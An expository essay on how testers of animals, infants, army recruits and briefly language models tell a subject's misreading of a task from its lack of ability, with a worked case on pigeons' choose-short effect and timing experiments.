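# The instructions problem: telling what a subject takes a test to be from what it can do

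## What the instructions problem is

Psychologists who test a person's memory usually tell the person what to do, for example to recall as many words as possible from a list presented earlier. They cannot tell a rat or a pigeon what to do, and Thomas Zentall, a psychologist at the University of Kentucky who works mainly with pigeons, calls this difficulty the problem of "instructions". In *The Value of Research in Comparative Cognition*, Zentall (2018) writes that testers have to separate "what an animal understands the task to be" from the animal's ability to perform it. Suppose a rat has learned a series of responses and an experimenter wants to know, some days later, whether it still remembers them. The rat has only the context to go on, such as the box it is standing in. Zentall allows that context may act as a cue to "do what you did in this context earlier". But the cue may also be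 ambiguous, and then a rat that remembers the series well can fail to produce it.

The same difficulty arises with infants, who cannot yet follow instructions. It also arises, in a different form, with AI systems, even though they can follow instructions. With any subject, a low score may mean that the subject lacks the ability or that it was doing something other than what the tester intended.

Zentall arrived at the problem by studying forgetting. His *Vita* lists a 1970 paper, *Effects of Context Change on Forgetting in Rats*, which he credited in 2018 with the idea of context as a cue. A rat that learns in one setting and fails in a changed one may still remember what it learned but lack the cue for what to do. In 1997 he published *Animal Memory: The Role of "Instructions"*. In *Support for a theory of memory for event duration*, Zentall (1999) used the idea of instructions to criticise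 a theory of how pigeons remember the length of an event, arguing that any such theory has to distinguish actual memory loss from ambiguity in the test trial.

*Instructional Ambiguity in the Discrimination of and Memory for the Duration of a Stimulus* (Zentall, 2006) advises experimenters to imagine the task from the animal's side. Instructional ambiguity arises when the context cues fit more than one reading of the task. In a footnote, Zentall concedes that some readers will find the phrase too anthropomorphic and offers "generalization decrement" instead, a term for the drop in a trained response when conditions differ from those of training. He treats the two terms as interchangeable, though arguably they are not quite the same. A decrement suggests a weaker or noisier version of the trained behaviour, while a subject that has misread the task may respond consistently to something else.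 The practical advice is the same under both names. The 2018 article states generally that a test under conditions that differ from training may not give a true estimate of the ability, so experimenters should keep the difference small.

### Competence and performance

Misreading the task is one of several reasons a subject can do worse on a test than its knowledge allows. Linguists call what a speaker knows *competence* and what the speaker does on a given occasion *performance*. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in 1965, and psychologists have since applied it to infants and animals. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" despite knowing the past tense of "swim". Someone who speaks only English and fails to understand a sentence of Mandarin, however, lacks the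 knowledge itself. Firestone acknowledges that theorists still argue over what competence is, but a tester needs the distinction because a wrong answer looks the same whether the subject lacks the knowledge or has it and fails to show it.

The distinction has changed what psychologists believe about infants. Babies drop their favourite toys without seeming to worry about where they will land. This could be because they do not know that unsupported objects fall, or because they have poor control of their hands. When experimenters showed them puppet shows and timed how long they looked, the infants stared longer at objects that floated in mid-air than at objects resting on a surface. In the everyday "test" of dropping toys, hand control was an auxiliary demand, which is something a test requires besides the ability in question.

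A test without instructions adds an auxiliary demand, because the subject must first work out what the test is. Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025), in *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*, call this the inference problem. They were responding to experiments in which a subject must, for example, press one button after a screen turns blue and then yellow, and another button after any other combination. Human adults find such tasks trivially easy. Bonobos had not learned one of them after 2,400 trials, and some researchers concluded that humans have a special memory for sequences. Reindl and colleagues object that the task requires both remembering a sequence and realising that the two colours form one. People are used to sequences such as counting and music, so they arrive primed to look for one.

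To make the order matter visibly, Reindl and colleagues built a task around a tube. The experimenter drops in a balled-up paper towel and a reward, and the reward stays in the tube only if the towel went in first. Human participants did better when this physical connection determined whether they got the reward than when it did not. The animal results are much more limited. One chimpanzee reached the criterion, after 324 trials, the monkeys mostly failed the training, and too few chimpanzees got far enough to allow a comparison. The researchers report that their task made heavy demands on self-control and working memory, so the design removed one auxiliary demand but introduced others.

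### Reward training, matching-to-sample and chance

When experimenters can't use words, they mostly convey a task through reward. Psychologists call this operant conditioning, in which an animal's behaviour changes in response to its consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* gives the example of a cat that tries many things on a puzzle box with food inside. Some open the box by accident, and over repeated attempts the cat does more of those and less of the rest until it opens the box quickly. Reward is a rough substitute for an instruction, because an animal learns what gets rewarded, and several different rules may lead to the same reward.

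Much pigeon research uses a task called matching-to-sample. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* (Zentall, 2021) describes a version in which the pigeon faces three pecking keys in a row. The middle key lights up red or green as the sample. When the pigeon pecks it, the two side keys light up, one red and one green. The pigeon gets grain only if it then pecks the side key that matches the sample. The experimenter varies which side is correct so that a bird cannot succeed by always pecking left. To turn the procedure into a memory test, the experimenter switches the sample off and waits before lighting the side keys. This wait is called the retention interval, and the pause between trials is called the intertrial interval.

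A pigeon that does well in training may have learned to peck whichever key matches the sample, or it may have learned two separate habits, pecking red after red and green after green. Either way it earns grain on every trial, so we can't tell from its score which it has learned.

To interpret any score, a tester needs to know the chance level, which is the average score that guessing would produce. With two options, it is 50%. A guesser can score higher by luck, getting 15 or more of 20 trials right about 2% of the time, so experimenters run many trials before they claim that an animal has learned.

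The calculation also depends on an assumption about what the subject is doing. In a related procedure, the oddity task, three keys light up, two in one colour and one in another, and a pigeon earns grain by pecking the odd one. Random pecking would be right 33% of the time. In one experiment that Zentall recounts, the pigeons generally rose to 50% and then learned little more. They had developed a preference for one colour, and since either colour is the odd one on half the trials, a bird that always pecks its favourite scores 50% without any grasp of oddity. A tester who compared the birds only with random pecking would have greatly overestimated what they understood. The gap between random pecking and picking by colour is wider in a later version with 25 stimuli, where a random peck is right 4% of the time and picking by colour alone is right 50% of the time.

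### Other reasons for failing

An animal may fail a test because it cannot perceive the difference that matters, cannot make the required movement, or does not want the reward enough. In 1987 the psychologist Macphail proposed that such factors, rather than differences in intellect, largely explain why some vertebrate species do better than others on tests of intelligence. Zentall gives an example from research on "learning to learn" that shows why the proposal has some appeal. Experimenters gave monkeys a series of problems in which they had to find out which of two objects brought a reward. After about 60 problems, the monkeys chose correctly on the second trial of a new problem about 98% of the time, up from about 65% at the start. Rats on a similar series reached only about 75% after 78 problems. But when other researchers replaced the objects with smells, rats improved at a rate that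 rivalled the monkeys', so the earlier gap may not have meant that monkeys are cleverer.

The oddity task has a similar history. Pigeons did poorly with three keys but learned quickly when the odd stimulus appeared among 24 identical ones, apparently because it stood out more. We don't need to suppose that the animals in either case misunderstood anything. The relevant difference was hard to perceive, and changing the display or the sense the animals had to use made it easier to perceive.

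Forgetting is another ordinary cause of failure. A pigeon may know what it should do but have forgotten the sample during the delay. Misreading the task differs from all these other causes because the subject may be performing well, but by a rule that the tester did not set. This difference can show up in the pattern of answers. A subject that cannot see or remember the sample should drift towards guessing, whereas one that follows the wrong rule may keep making the same error, and may even score below chance.

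*Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (2020), a review of research on birds, says it is often impossible to tell why an animal failed a test, and describes this as a long-standing flaw of comparative psychology. Testers can give every species the same task, but it may suit some of them badly. If they instead adapt the task to each species, small changes in context may alter how the animals interpret it, and the scores are no longer comparable.

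### Denying an ability and crediting one

When a subject misunderstands the task, an evaluator can wrongly conclude that the subject lacks an ability or that it has one.

*Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Fail a What-Where-When Task but Find Rewards* (2011) illustrates the risk of wrongly denying an ability. Eight chimpanzees watched an experimenter hide food and later had the chance to look for it. Even after only 15 minutes, none of them chose the baited cups more often than expected by chance. But other studies had found that chimpanzees remember where food is for as long as three days, and these animals did find rewards, by learning to associate food with particular locations instead of using what they had just seen. The researchers point out that their procedure assumed the animals understood at least that they could recover food from where they had watched it being hidden. If that assumption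 was wrong, the animals were looking for food by a rule of their own, and the test provided very little evidence about their memory. Their failure would then leave open whether they could have remembered what, where and when under better conditions.

Zentall concludes from such cases that failure to find an ability in a species is no evidence that the species lacks it. Firestone is more willing to count failures as evidence, provided that the tester has dealt with the obvious obstacles. His example is Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee whom researchers raised among people and taught American Sign Language, because a chimpanzee's vocal tract might be the only thing that kept it from speaking. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. Firestone's view seems more usable, since on Zentall's wording no number of failures would count as evidence against an ability. But it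 requires the tester to have thought of the right obstacles, and it is easier to overlook a subject's misunderstanding of the test than an unsuitable vocal tract.

A tester wrongly credits a subject with an ability when the subject's own rule produces the answers the tester wanted. *Object permanence in rooks (Corvus frugilegus)* (2024) discusses a test of this kind. Object permanence is the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. In the harder versions of the test, an experimenter moves a concealed object past several barriers and leaves it behind one of them. If the subject then searches the barriers in order, the tester may infer that it has mentally reconstructed the object's path, but a subject that looks behind everything will make many of the same searches. The pigeons with a favourite colour were a milder case, because their rule worked only half the time. A rule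 that works every time is more dangerous, because the score gives the tester no reason to check how the subject got its answers.

### Why words do not remove the problem

Instructions help human subjects a great deal, but they never cover everything. Someone asked to recall as many words as possible may not be told whether the order matters or whether a wrong guess counts against them. Adults fill in such gaps from long experience of tests and games. Reindl and colleagues make a similar point about what people bring to sequence tasks. In their study, children found the version without the physical connection difficult until the age of 10 or 11. Limited working memory may explain part of that difficulty, but the result also fits the idea that people learn over time what a tester wants.

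A language model, a program that generates text in response to text, has the same gaps to fill. Even when the question in its prompt (the text the tester gives it) is clear, the model may have to infer whether the tester wants one word or an explanation, and a best guess or an admission of doubt. If the test allows only one reply, the model cannot get clarification first. Suppose the question is what the capital of Australia is, and the scorer, another program, accepts only the word "Canberra". A model that replies with a correct full sentence gets the same mark as a model that cannot name the capital.

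## Conveying a task without words

A tester cannot ask a pigeon or chimpanzee even an incomplete question. The tester can instead train the subject with rewards, rely on the setting as a cue, demonstrate what to do, build the test around something the subject already wants, or record a reaction that requires no task.

### Reward training and transfer

Reward can convey fairly abstract questions. A child who hears that Alice is taller than Betty, and Betty taller than Carol, can work out that Alice is taller than Carol. Psychologists call this transitive inference, and Zentall describes how experimenters have tested animals on a version of it. They use five stimuli, such as colours, labelled A to E. The animal sees them in pairs and gets a reward for choosing A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. The experimenters then offer it B and D, which it has never seen together. They avoid testing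 A against E because A has always brought a reward and E never has. Monkeys, apes, rats and pigeons have all preferred B.

The preference fits an inference about order, but it also fits narrower rules. An animal might choose B because B has brought it more rewards than D. Experimenters tested this by giving pigeons many extra trials with D and E, which added to D's rewards, and the birds still preferred B. B could also gain some of A's value, because the two appear together and choosing A is always rewarded. Zentall and his colleagues evened out this advantage by rewarding choices of A, C and E only half the time, and the preference remained. These experiments make both alternatives less likely, but the experimenters had to think of each one before they could test it.

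Testers usually check what a subject has learned with a transfer test. They train the subject to a set level of accuracy and then present new items. A pigeon that has learned to match should peck blue after seeing blue, whereas one that has learned separate habits for red and green has no habit to apply to blue. But many animals are wary of anything new, so a pigeon that understands matching may still avoid the blue key. Testers can reduce this problem by training with many stimuli, but then the new items may resemble some of the old ones, and the subject may succeed by treating them like the old ones.

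Fear of novelty affects test scores in different ways, so testers cannot allow for it by adding a few points. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* (2020), a review that concentrates on primates, reports that chimpanzees and orang-utans that approached new things quickly did better on some tests of physical reasoning. Among ruffed lemurs, shyer animals did better on social tests. Temperament made no difference to the scores of baboons and long-tailed macaques.

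In an experiment published in 1981, Zentall and his colleagues trained some pigeons to choose the colour that matched a sample and others to choose the colour that did not. They then replaced one of the two options with another colour that the birds already knew, so that no stimulus was new. Among the birds trained to avoid the match, accuracy fell when the experimenters replaced the matching colour, which was the wrong answer, and held up when they replaced the correct one. If these birds had learned which colour to peck after each sample, such as green after red, replacing the correct colour should have hurt their accuracy. Zentall concludes that both groups looked for the match, one to peck it and the other to avoid it. The second group could still have learned to avoid each colour separately.

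### Context as an instruction

The easiest way to instruct a subject is to put it back in the setting where it learned the task. Changing the conditions can spoil this cue, so Zentall advises keeping tests similar to training. For example, pigeons that have never experienced a delay within a trial may take one to mean that the trial is over.

The advice conflicts with a transfer test, which requires something to change. If the test is identical to training, a good score may show only that the subject can repeat what it did in training. A sensible compromise is to change the one thing under study and keep everything else the same. In one experiment, pigeons first learned to peck a circle after either a red light or a vertical line, and a dot after either a green light or a horizontal line. They then learned to peck blue after red and white after green. When the experimenters showed them the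 vertical line with a choice of blue or white, the birds chose blue without further training. Only the combination was new, since the birds had seen every stimulus before and knew the procedure.

A familiar setting doesn't guarantee that the subject will keep trying. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* describes marmosets that took a very simple memory test, with no delay, before and after a series of harder sessions with delays. They beat chance both times but did worse the second time. The reviewers suspect the animals had lost motivation. A tester who saw only the later session would have underestimated them, even though the task and setting were the same.

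### Pantomime and the Army Beta test

A demonstration can convey a task the subject has never done. The subject still has to work out which features of the example matter, and the demonstrator may accidentally give away an answer.

At the end of the First World War, the US Army used demonstration to give an intelligence test, the Army Beta, to recruits who were not fluent in written and spoken English. Fluent recruits took a different test, the Army Alpha. Between April 1918 and January 1919, 483,469 men took the Beta. *Stephen Jay Gould's Analysis of the Army Beta Test* (Warne, Burton and colleagues, 2019) describes how examiners explained the tasks with pantomime, simple commands and worked examples on a blackboard. They held up a small model to show that a drawing represented a stack of cubes, and moved paper shapes around to show how they made a square. Assistants could add brief explanations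 in languages such as Russian and Italian. Recruits had at most three minutes for each of the seven subtests, which included mazes, number comparisons and pictures with a missing part to draw in.

Stephen Jay Gould (1981), in *The Mismeasure of Man*, called it "ludicrous" to believe that the Beta measured intelligence under these conditions. He argued that many recruits had not understood the instructions, citing mainly the number who scored zero on some subtests. Warne and colleagues reply that zeros were less common than he implied. On the histograms Gould used, the share of men scoring zero ranged from about 0.6% on picture completion to about 9.7% on the geometric puzzles, and averaged about 5%. Trials of the test had shown that the subtests whose instructions Gould thought unclear were also the hardest, so difficulty could explain many of the zeros.

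Those percentages come from men who were literate enough to also take the Alpha, so they probably understate the confusion among the men the army designed the Beta for. Across all Beta examinees, 2.6% scored below 5 out of a possible 118, which suggests that total incomprehension was rare. But a recruit who misunderstood two subtests and did well on the others would have received a mediocre total, and nobody could tell from it what had gone wrong.

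Warne and colleagues get better evidence from comparing native-born and foreign-born recruits. Among white draftees with a fourth-grade education, the foreign-born men scored slightly higher. Among those with an eighth-grade education, the native-born median was only 1.9 points higher. If poor English had prevented many men from following the pantomime, we would expect a larger gap. However, almost 70% of the foreign-born draftees had lived in the United States for more than five years. Men who failed the Alpha often did much better on the Beta, which suggests the pantomime removed at least part of the language barrier.

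Gould's criticism of what the examiners left out is better supported. They told men taking the Alpha that nobody expected a perfect score, but didn't tell men taking the Beta. Gould gave the Beta to 53 of his students at Harvard, and most could not finish three of the subtests. He reports that on two of these the students understood what to do but could not write fast enough. A recruit who assumed he should work slowly and carefully would have lost marks.

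Warne and colleagues also gave the test to 205 American college students, whose scores correlated modestly (0.38) with their self-reported college admissions test scores. This correlation bears on whether the Beta measured intelligence, but not on how men who had barely held a pencil understood the pantomime. The army's psychologists recognised that a man might score zero because he had low ability or because he hadn't understood the instructions, and that they couldn't tell which from the test alone. They planned to examine the lowest scorers individually, but they were short of staff and many of those men never got a second examination.

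### Using a goal the subject already has

Chimpanzees want bananas without being trained to, so a test in which a chimpanzee can get a banana only by using the ability in question needs much less instruction. Researchers came to rely on this idea when they studied whether chimpanzees understand what others see, know and believe. *Animal mindreading* (Heyes, 2015), a critical review of the field, traces the change through three experiments.

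In 1979, Woodruff and Premack tested whether chimpanzees could learn to deceive. The chimpanzee watched someone put food in one of two containers out of its reach. A trainer came in and searched whichever container the animal seemed to indicate. A trainer dressed in green handed over any food he found, while a trainer dressed in white kept it. The chimpanzees learned to point to the full container for the green trainer and the empty one for the white trainer. They could have learned which container to point to for each colour of clothing without thinking about what the trainer believed, even though the behaviour looks like lying.

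Povinelli and colleagues (1990) randomly swapped two trainers' roles so that chimpanzees could not use clothing as a cue. One trainer, the Knower, watched food go into one of four cups. The other, the Guesser, entered afterwards. The chimpanzee could see that a cup had been filled, but not which one. Each trainer then pointed to a cup, and the chimpanzee got the food only if it chose the Knower's. Two chimpanzees mastered the task, but they may have done so by choosing whoever had been in the room when the cup was filled. In a transfer test, both trainers therefore stayed in the room and the Guesser wore a bag over his head. The chimpanzees favoured the Knower over 30 trials, but a later analysis found that they had performed at chance in the first five, so they probably learned a new rule about bags during the test.

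Other designs with helpful humans also produced failures. Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008) describe one in which chimpanzees failed a non-verbal test of false belief that five-year-old children passed readily.

Hare, Call and Tomasello suggested in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?* (2001) that the helpfulness was the problem. Chimpanzees almost always compete for food that one animal can keep to itself, so they may not understand why anyone would tell them where it is. In an experiment published the previous year, Hare and his colleagues had made a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee compete for food. The two entered a room from opposite sides, and the dominant took whatever food it could see. The subordinate went more often for food that a barrier hid from the dominant.

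The 2001 experiments tested whether subordinates also considered what the dominant had seen earlier. The subordinate watched a person place fruit behind one of two barriers while the dominant's door was either open or closed. On some trials, the person moved the fruit after the door had closed. At release, the dominant's door stayed shut until the subordinate had set off, so the subordinate could not simply react to its rival's movements. The nine subordinates got more of the fruit when the dominant did not know where it was. They also adjusted when the experimenters replaced a dominant that had watched with one that had not. But when there were two hidden pieces and the dominant had seen only one of them, subordinates did not consistently choose the other. The researchers attributed this failure to the changed form of the competition, not to a lack of understanding. They may be right, but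 a tester could excuse almost any failure in a similar way.

Hare and Tomasello (2004), in *Chimpanzees are more skilful in competitive than in cooperative cognitive tasks*, compared competitive and cooperative situations in four experiments using two tasks. Chimpanzees did better on both tasks when they were competing. In one task, they chose at random when a helpful person pointed to the container with food, but found the food when a rival strained to reach that container.

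Herrmann and Tomasello (2006), in *Apes' and children's understanding of cooperative and competitive motives*, followed this up with ten chimpanzees and two bonobos. When an experimenter helpfully pointed to the one of two containers that held food, the apes chose it 56% of the time, not reliably better than the 50% expected by chance. When she held out her palm towards the container with food and firmly told them not to take it, they chose it 69% of the time. Children aged 18 months showed the same pattern, while two-year-olds did better with the helpful pointing.

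However, MacLean and Hare (2015), in *Bonobos and chimpanzees exploit helpful but not prohibitive gestures*, found the reverse. A person pointed to one of two pieces of banana, which were in plain view on either side of a table. For half of the 40 apes, the person was cooperative, and the apes had to take the piece the person pointed to. They did so 69% of the time. For the other half, the person was a competitor, and the apes had to take the other piece. They did so only 42% of the time, significantly worse than chance.

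The two studies used the word "competitive" for different demands. An ape that moved towards any outstretched arm would have found the food in Herrmann and Tomasello's forbidding condition and missed it in MacLean and Hare's competitive one. That habit can't fully explain the results, because such an ape would also have done well with Herrmann and Tomasello's helpful pointing. Most of MacLean and Hare's apes had been in earlier experiments with helpful gestures, which may have taught them to follow a pointing hand. Putting subjects in competition did not ensure that they understood what the tester wanted.

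Heyes also objects that the results of the food competitions have been hard to repeat. *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?* (Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli, 2002) reports eight experiments based on the 2000 study. The subordinates again ended up with more hidden than visible food, but they did not show the preference for hidden food that was the important result of the 2000 study. Heyes also thinks the dominants' behaviour may have influenced the subordinates, since a dominant that knows where the food is can get there faster and scare off its rival. The head start was meant to prevent this, but she doubts that the experimenters had enough control.

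Heyes's more general objection would apply even if the results were perfectly repeatable. A subordinate may have learned that a rival that is visible while someone hides food tends to get the food, and it could hold back for that reason without any idea of what the rival has seen or knows. Because the competitions involve no training, the tester doesn't know which cues the subject already relied on. Heyes recommends going back to training subjects and then giving them carefully chosen transfer tests, which can separate one cue from another. She seems right that a subject could succeed in the competitions by using a learned cue. But Hare and his colleagues have a good point that a chimpanzee that does badly when a person helps it may only be puzzled by the help.

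### Recording where a subject looks

Testers can also set no task and record what a subject does spontaneously. The usual example is infants' looking time, which experimenters measured in the puppet shows with floating objects. The infant has no instructions to misunderstand, but the tester has to interpret the looking and may misread it.

Suppose infants watch a screen swing backwards through a half circle until they get bored. The experimenter then puts a box in the screen's path. In one event the screen stops at the box, and in the other it swings all the way back as if the box were not there. If the infants look longer at the full swing, we might conclude that they know the hidden box still exists and should block the screen. Sceptics reply that the full swing involves more movement, and that infants sometimes prefer to look at what they have already seen. Experimenters can test the first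 explanation by showing both swings with the box out of the way. If the infants then look equally long at each, the extra movement does not explain the preference.

Even if infants look longer at an event because it violates an expectation, psychologists disagree about how much knowledge this implies. Some think infants have beliefs about objects, while others think they have only perceptual expectations, which they cannot yet reason with or use to guide their actions. In MacLean and Hare's study, some apes looked where the person was pointing but then made the wrong choice. The researchers conclude that apes follow the direction of a gesture more readily than they understand why someone is making it. Looking can also be harder to score than choice. Two people who coded the same sample of trials agreed less about where the apes had looked than about what they had chosen.

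| Way of conveying the task | Strength | Typical misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Reward training, then new items | Works with almost any animal, and the tester can vary one cue at a time | The subject learns a narrower rule that earns the same reward, or avoids the new items out of fear |
| Familiar context | Needs no extra training | The subject takes a change in conditions as a sign that the old task no longer applies |
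| Demonstration or pantomime | Can convey something new to people who share no language with the tester | The subject copies the example but misses an unstated requirement, such as speed |
| A goal the subject already has | Gives the subject a reason to use its abilities | The subject reaches the goal by a cue that the tester did not consider |
| Looking time | Requires no instructions and little motor skill | The tester takes interest in movement or familiarity for knowledge |

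## A worked case: what pigeons took a delay to mean

Zentall and other researchers have used experiments on how pigeons remember the length of an event to test whether the birds mistake an unfamiliar delay for the end of a trial. The task is simple, but psychologists still disagree about whether the birds' errors come from memory or from misreading the delay.

### The choose-short effect

In these experiments, the sample is usually a light that stays on for either a short time (2 seconds) or a long time (8 or 10 seconds). When it goes off, two side keys light up, one red and one green. The pigeon gets grain for pecking red after the short sample and green after the long one. This is a form of matching-to-sample in which the correct key does not look like the sample, so the bird has to learn which colour goes with which duration. During training, the keys light up as soon as the sample ends.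 Once the bird chooses accurately, the experimenter inserts delays of different lengths between the sample and the choice.

A bird that forgot the sample during the delay would have to guess, and its accuracy would fall towards 50% after both samples. In the early 1980s, Spetch and Wilkie found instead that accuracy after the short sample hardly fell as the delay grew, while accuracy after the long sample fell quickly and ended up below 50%. Pigeons that had just seen a 10-second light chose the key for a 2-second light more often than not. Psychologists call this the choose-short effect, and Zentall notes in his 2006 article that a delay of only 4 seconds can be enough to cause it. The high score after short samples isn't evidence of good memory, because a bird that always pecked red would be right every time the sample was short.

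Spetch and Wilkie proposed that remembered durations shrink. During training, the bird learns what fresh memories of short and long samples are like, and it later compares each new sample with these two standards. After a delay, the memory of a 10-second sample may have shrunk enough to be closer to the short standard. The memory of a 2-second sample shrinks too, but it is still closest to the short standard, so the bird still judges it correctly.

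The explanation also predicts an error in the opposite direction. If every training trial includes a delay, the bird's standards come from memories that have already shrunk, so a fresh memory of a short sample should seem too long. Spetch and Rusak (1989), in *Pigeons' memory for event duration*, report this result. They trained five pigeons with a constant 10-second delay, using 2 or 8 seconds of access to food as the sample. The birds were right on 86% of short-sample trials and 84% of long-sample trials. On occasional test trials, the researchers changed the delay. The birds leaned towards the "short" key after delays of 15 or 20 seconds, and towards the "long" key after a delay of 5 seconds or none. In a later chapter, *Time present and time past*, Spetch and Rusak (1992) write that there is strong support for the idea of a mismatch between the current memory and the learned standard,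 though they also describe results too complex for the original shrinking model.

Zentall finds the shrinking implausible. We would expect forgetting to make a memory vaguer, so that the bird sometimes remembers a duration as shorter than it was and sometimes as longer. It is not obvious why the errors should all be in the same direction, or why an animal's memory of 10 seconds should be so badly distorted within 4 seconds.

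### A delay that looks like the end of a trial

Zentall's alternative explanation is that the bird may mistake the delay for the intertrial interval. In most of these experiments, the chamber is dark during both. A bird trained without delays has experienced darkness only after a choice, when it no longer needs to remember the sample. On its first delay trial, the sample goes off, the chamber goes dark and the two keys light up. If the bird takes the darkness for the intertrial interval, it may treat the keys as part of a new trial in which the sample never appeared. The absence of a sample is more like a 2-second sample than a 10-second one, so the bird pecks the "short" key. A longer delay is more like the intertrial interval, so the bias should grow with the delay, as it does.

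If this is right, the bird could remember the 10-second sample well and still choose "short" because it takes the sample to be part of a trial that has ended. This is instructional ambiguity, since the darkness is consistent with two interpretations of the task.

The two explanations predict similar scores in the standard experiment. But if the bird is confusing the delay with the intertrial interval, making them look different should improve its scores. It shouldn't matter whether the chamber was light or dark before the trial began if memories shrink over the delay.

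Zentall credits Spetch and Rusak with a first test in 1992. When the delay and the intertrial interval were both dark or both lit, they found a clear choose-short effect. When one was dark and the other lit, accuracy after long and short samples fell at about the same rate.

Spetch and Rusak also had reason to expect this result. In 1989, they suggested that a pigeon judges a sample's duration relative to the "background" time around it, meaning the intertrial interval plus the delay. A longer delay adds to the background and makes the sample seem shorter. They reasoned that a pigeon would combine the two periods only if they were similar, and asked whether it mattered that the chamber was dark during both. The test therefore counts against simple shrinking, but it does not favour Zentall's explanation over theirs.

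Sherburne, Zentall and Kaiser (1998) tested the confusion directly in *Timing in Pigeons*. As Zentall describes the design, they trained pigeons to distinguish 2-second from 10-second samples with no delay. Between trials, the chamber was dark for some birds and lit by a bright houselight for others. They then tested both groups with delays of up to 4 seconds. Half the delays were dark and half were lit.

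| | Dark delay | Lit delay |
|---|---|---|
| Dark intertrial interval | Choose-short effect | No choose-short effect |
| Lit intertrial interval | No choose-short effect | Choose-short effect |

Crossing the conditions rules out an explanation based on light alone. Pinto and Mota, in *Number-of-responses matching in pigeons (Columba livia)*, cite several older experiments in which light during a delay made animals less accurate at matching what they had seen. If Sherburne and colleagues had tested only the birds with dark intertrial intervals, a sceptic could have argued that the lit delays hid the bias by disrupting memory for both samples. But for the birds with lit intertrial intervals, dark delays removed the bias. The bias therefore depended on whether the delay resembled the intertrial interval.

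In his 2018 article, Zentall credits the effect of a lit intertrial interval to a 2000 paper by Dorrance, Kaiser and Zentall. The 1998 paper is the better citation for this effect, because its birds had no experience of delays before the test. The 2000 experiments trained pigeons with delays from the start, so familiarity with delays, as well as the lighting, could have changed their choices.

### Training with delays from the start

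A delay that looks nothing like the intertrial interval is still new to a bird trained without delays. The keys don't appear when the bird expects them, and it may not know to keep the sample in mind until they do. A longer delay is also less like anything it has experienced, so accuracy could fall steadily with the length of the delay even if the bird had forgotten nothing.

Dorrance, Kaiser and Zentall tried to remove this problem by including delays of 0, 1, 2 and 4 seconds from the beginning of training. To avoid confusing poor memory with incomplete learning, they counted only sessions in which a bird scored above 75% for both short and long samples on trials without a delay. Zentall reports that accuracy was almost the same at 4 seconds as with no delay and that there was no choose-short effect. In a second experiment, the delays were 0, 4, 8 and 16 seconds. Accuracy fell as the delay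 grew, but by a similar amount for both samples, and it was still above 60% after 16 seconds. In the older experiments, accuracy after the long sample had fallen below 50% with a delay of 4 seconds.

The first experiment was less tidy than this account suggests. One group of birds, for whom the delays looked like the intertrial intervals, showed no clear choose-short effect even when the delays rose to 8 seconds. Another group, for whom the two looked different, developed a bias towards the "long" key. These birds seemed to be timing through the delay as though it were part of the sample. In the second experiment, the researchers discouraged this by using long delays and making them very distinct from the intertrial intervals.

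The bias towards "long" points to another way a pigeon can misread the task. As Pinto and Sousa observe in *Choice Biases in No-sample and Delay Testing in Pigeons (Columba livia)* (2021), an experimenter testing memory for colour can keep colours out of the delay, but in a test of memory for time the delay is itself a duration. A pigeon that gets grain for judging durations has some reason to include the delay in its judgement. Making the delay look different from the intertrial interval removed one reason for confusion in this group, but may have encouraged the pigeons to count the delay as part of the duration they were judging.

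The results also suggest that familiarity with the delay matters at least as much as lighting. Spetch and Rusak's pigeons in 1989 had dark delays and dark intertrial intervals, yet they were about 85% accurate after a 10-second delay that occurred on every trial. In earlier work, the choose-short errors disappeared within a session or two when experimenters lengthened the delay on every trial of a session, but lasted for many sessions when longer delays came only occasionally. Zentall could explain this by saying that the birds quickly learn that darkness no longer ends the trial, but a supporter of shrinking could say that they quickly form new standards for the longer delay.

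Other birds trained with varied delays did show a bias. In *Temporal context effects in pigeons' memory for event duration* (1992), Spetch and Rusak report that such birds chose "short" more often as the delay increased, even while still learning the task. The bias was smallest at an intermediate delay, which suggests that the birds had formed a standard based on the average delay. If so, training with mixed delays will not remove the bias in every case, since some delays will always be longer than the average.

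### A gap in a timed signal

Zentall applies the same reasoning to experiments in which an animal shows when it expects food. Suppose a light comes on and the first peck after 30 seconds brings grain. A pigeon learns to peck faster as the 30-second mark approaches. The experimenter then includes some "empty" trials, in which the light stays on but no grain comes. Over many such trials, the average rate of pecking peaks at about 30 seconds and then declines, so psychologists call this the peak procedure.

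To find out how the bird keeps track of time, the experimenter can switch the light off for a few seconds during an empty trial. Suppose the light is on for 15 seconds, off for 5 and then on again. A bird that ignored the gap would still peck fastest at 30 seconds. One that paused its internal clock during the gap would have 15 seconds left to count when the light returned, so it would peck fastest at 35 seconds, 5 seconds late. One that reset its clock to zero would count a full 30 seconds from the return of the light and peck fastest at 50 seconds, 20 seconds late.

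Researchers have found pausing, resetting and results in between. In some early experiments rats paused and pigeons reset, but species alone does not explain the difference. In later experiments, albino rats paused when the signal was a light and reset when it was a fairly loud sound. Rats with normal pigmentation, which see better than albinos, tended to reset if the light was bright or the gap was long.

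One explanation is that the animal stops timing during the gap and its memory of the time before the gap starts to fade, with the fading faster if the gap is conspicuous. Buhusi, Paskalis and Cerutti found in *Time-sharing in pigeons* that the delay in pigeons' responding depended on how long the gap was and when it came. Zentall objects that if memory fades this way, a memory of 15 seconds may have to shrink to about 1 second during a 5-second gap. As with the choose-short effect, he thinks such rapid distortion would serve an animal badly.

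He proposes instead that the animal has learned to reset its clock between trials, and that it does the same during a gap that looks like the intertrial interval. Kaiser, Zentall and Neiman tested this with pigeons in 2002, using gaps of 6 and 15 seconds. The birds tended to reset the clock when the gap resembled the intertrial interval and to pause it when the two looked different. Buhusi and Meck got a similar result with rats in the same year by playing a noise between trials but not during the gap.

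These experiments are arguably better evidence for Zentall's view than the ones on the choose-short effect. A pigeon that resumes timing where it left off after a 15-second gap must have remembered how much time had passed before the gap. So memory can't fade as quickly as the rival explanation sometimes requires, at least when the gap is easy to tell from the pause between trials. It is also hard to see why fading during the gap should depend on what the chamber is like between trials.

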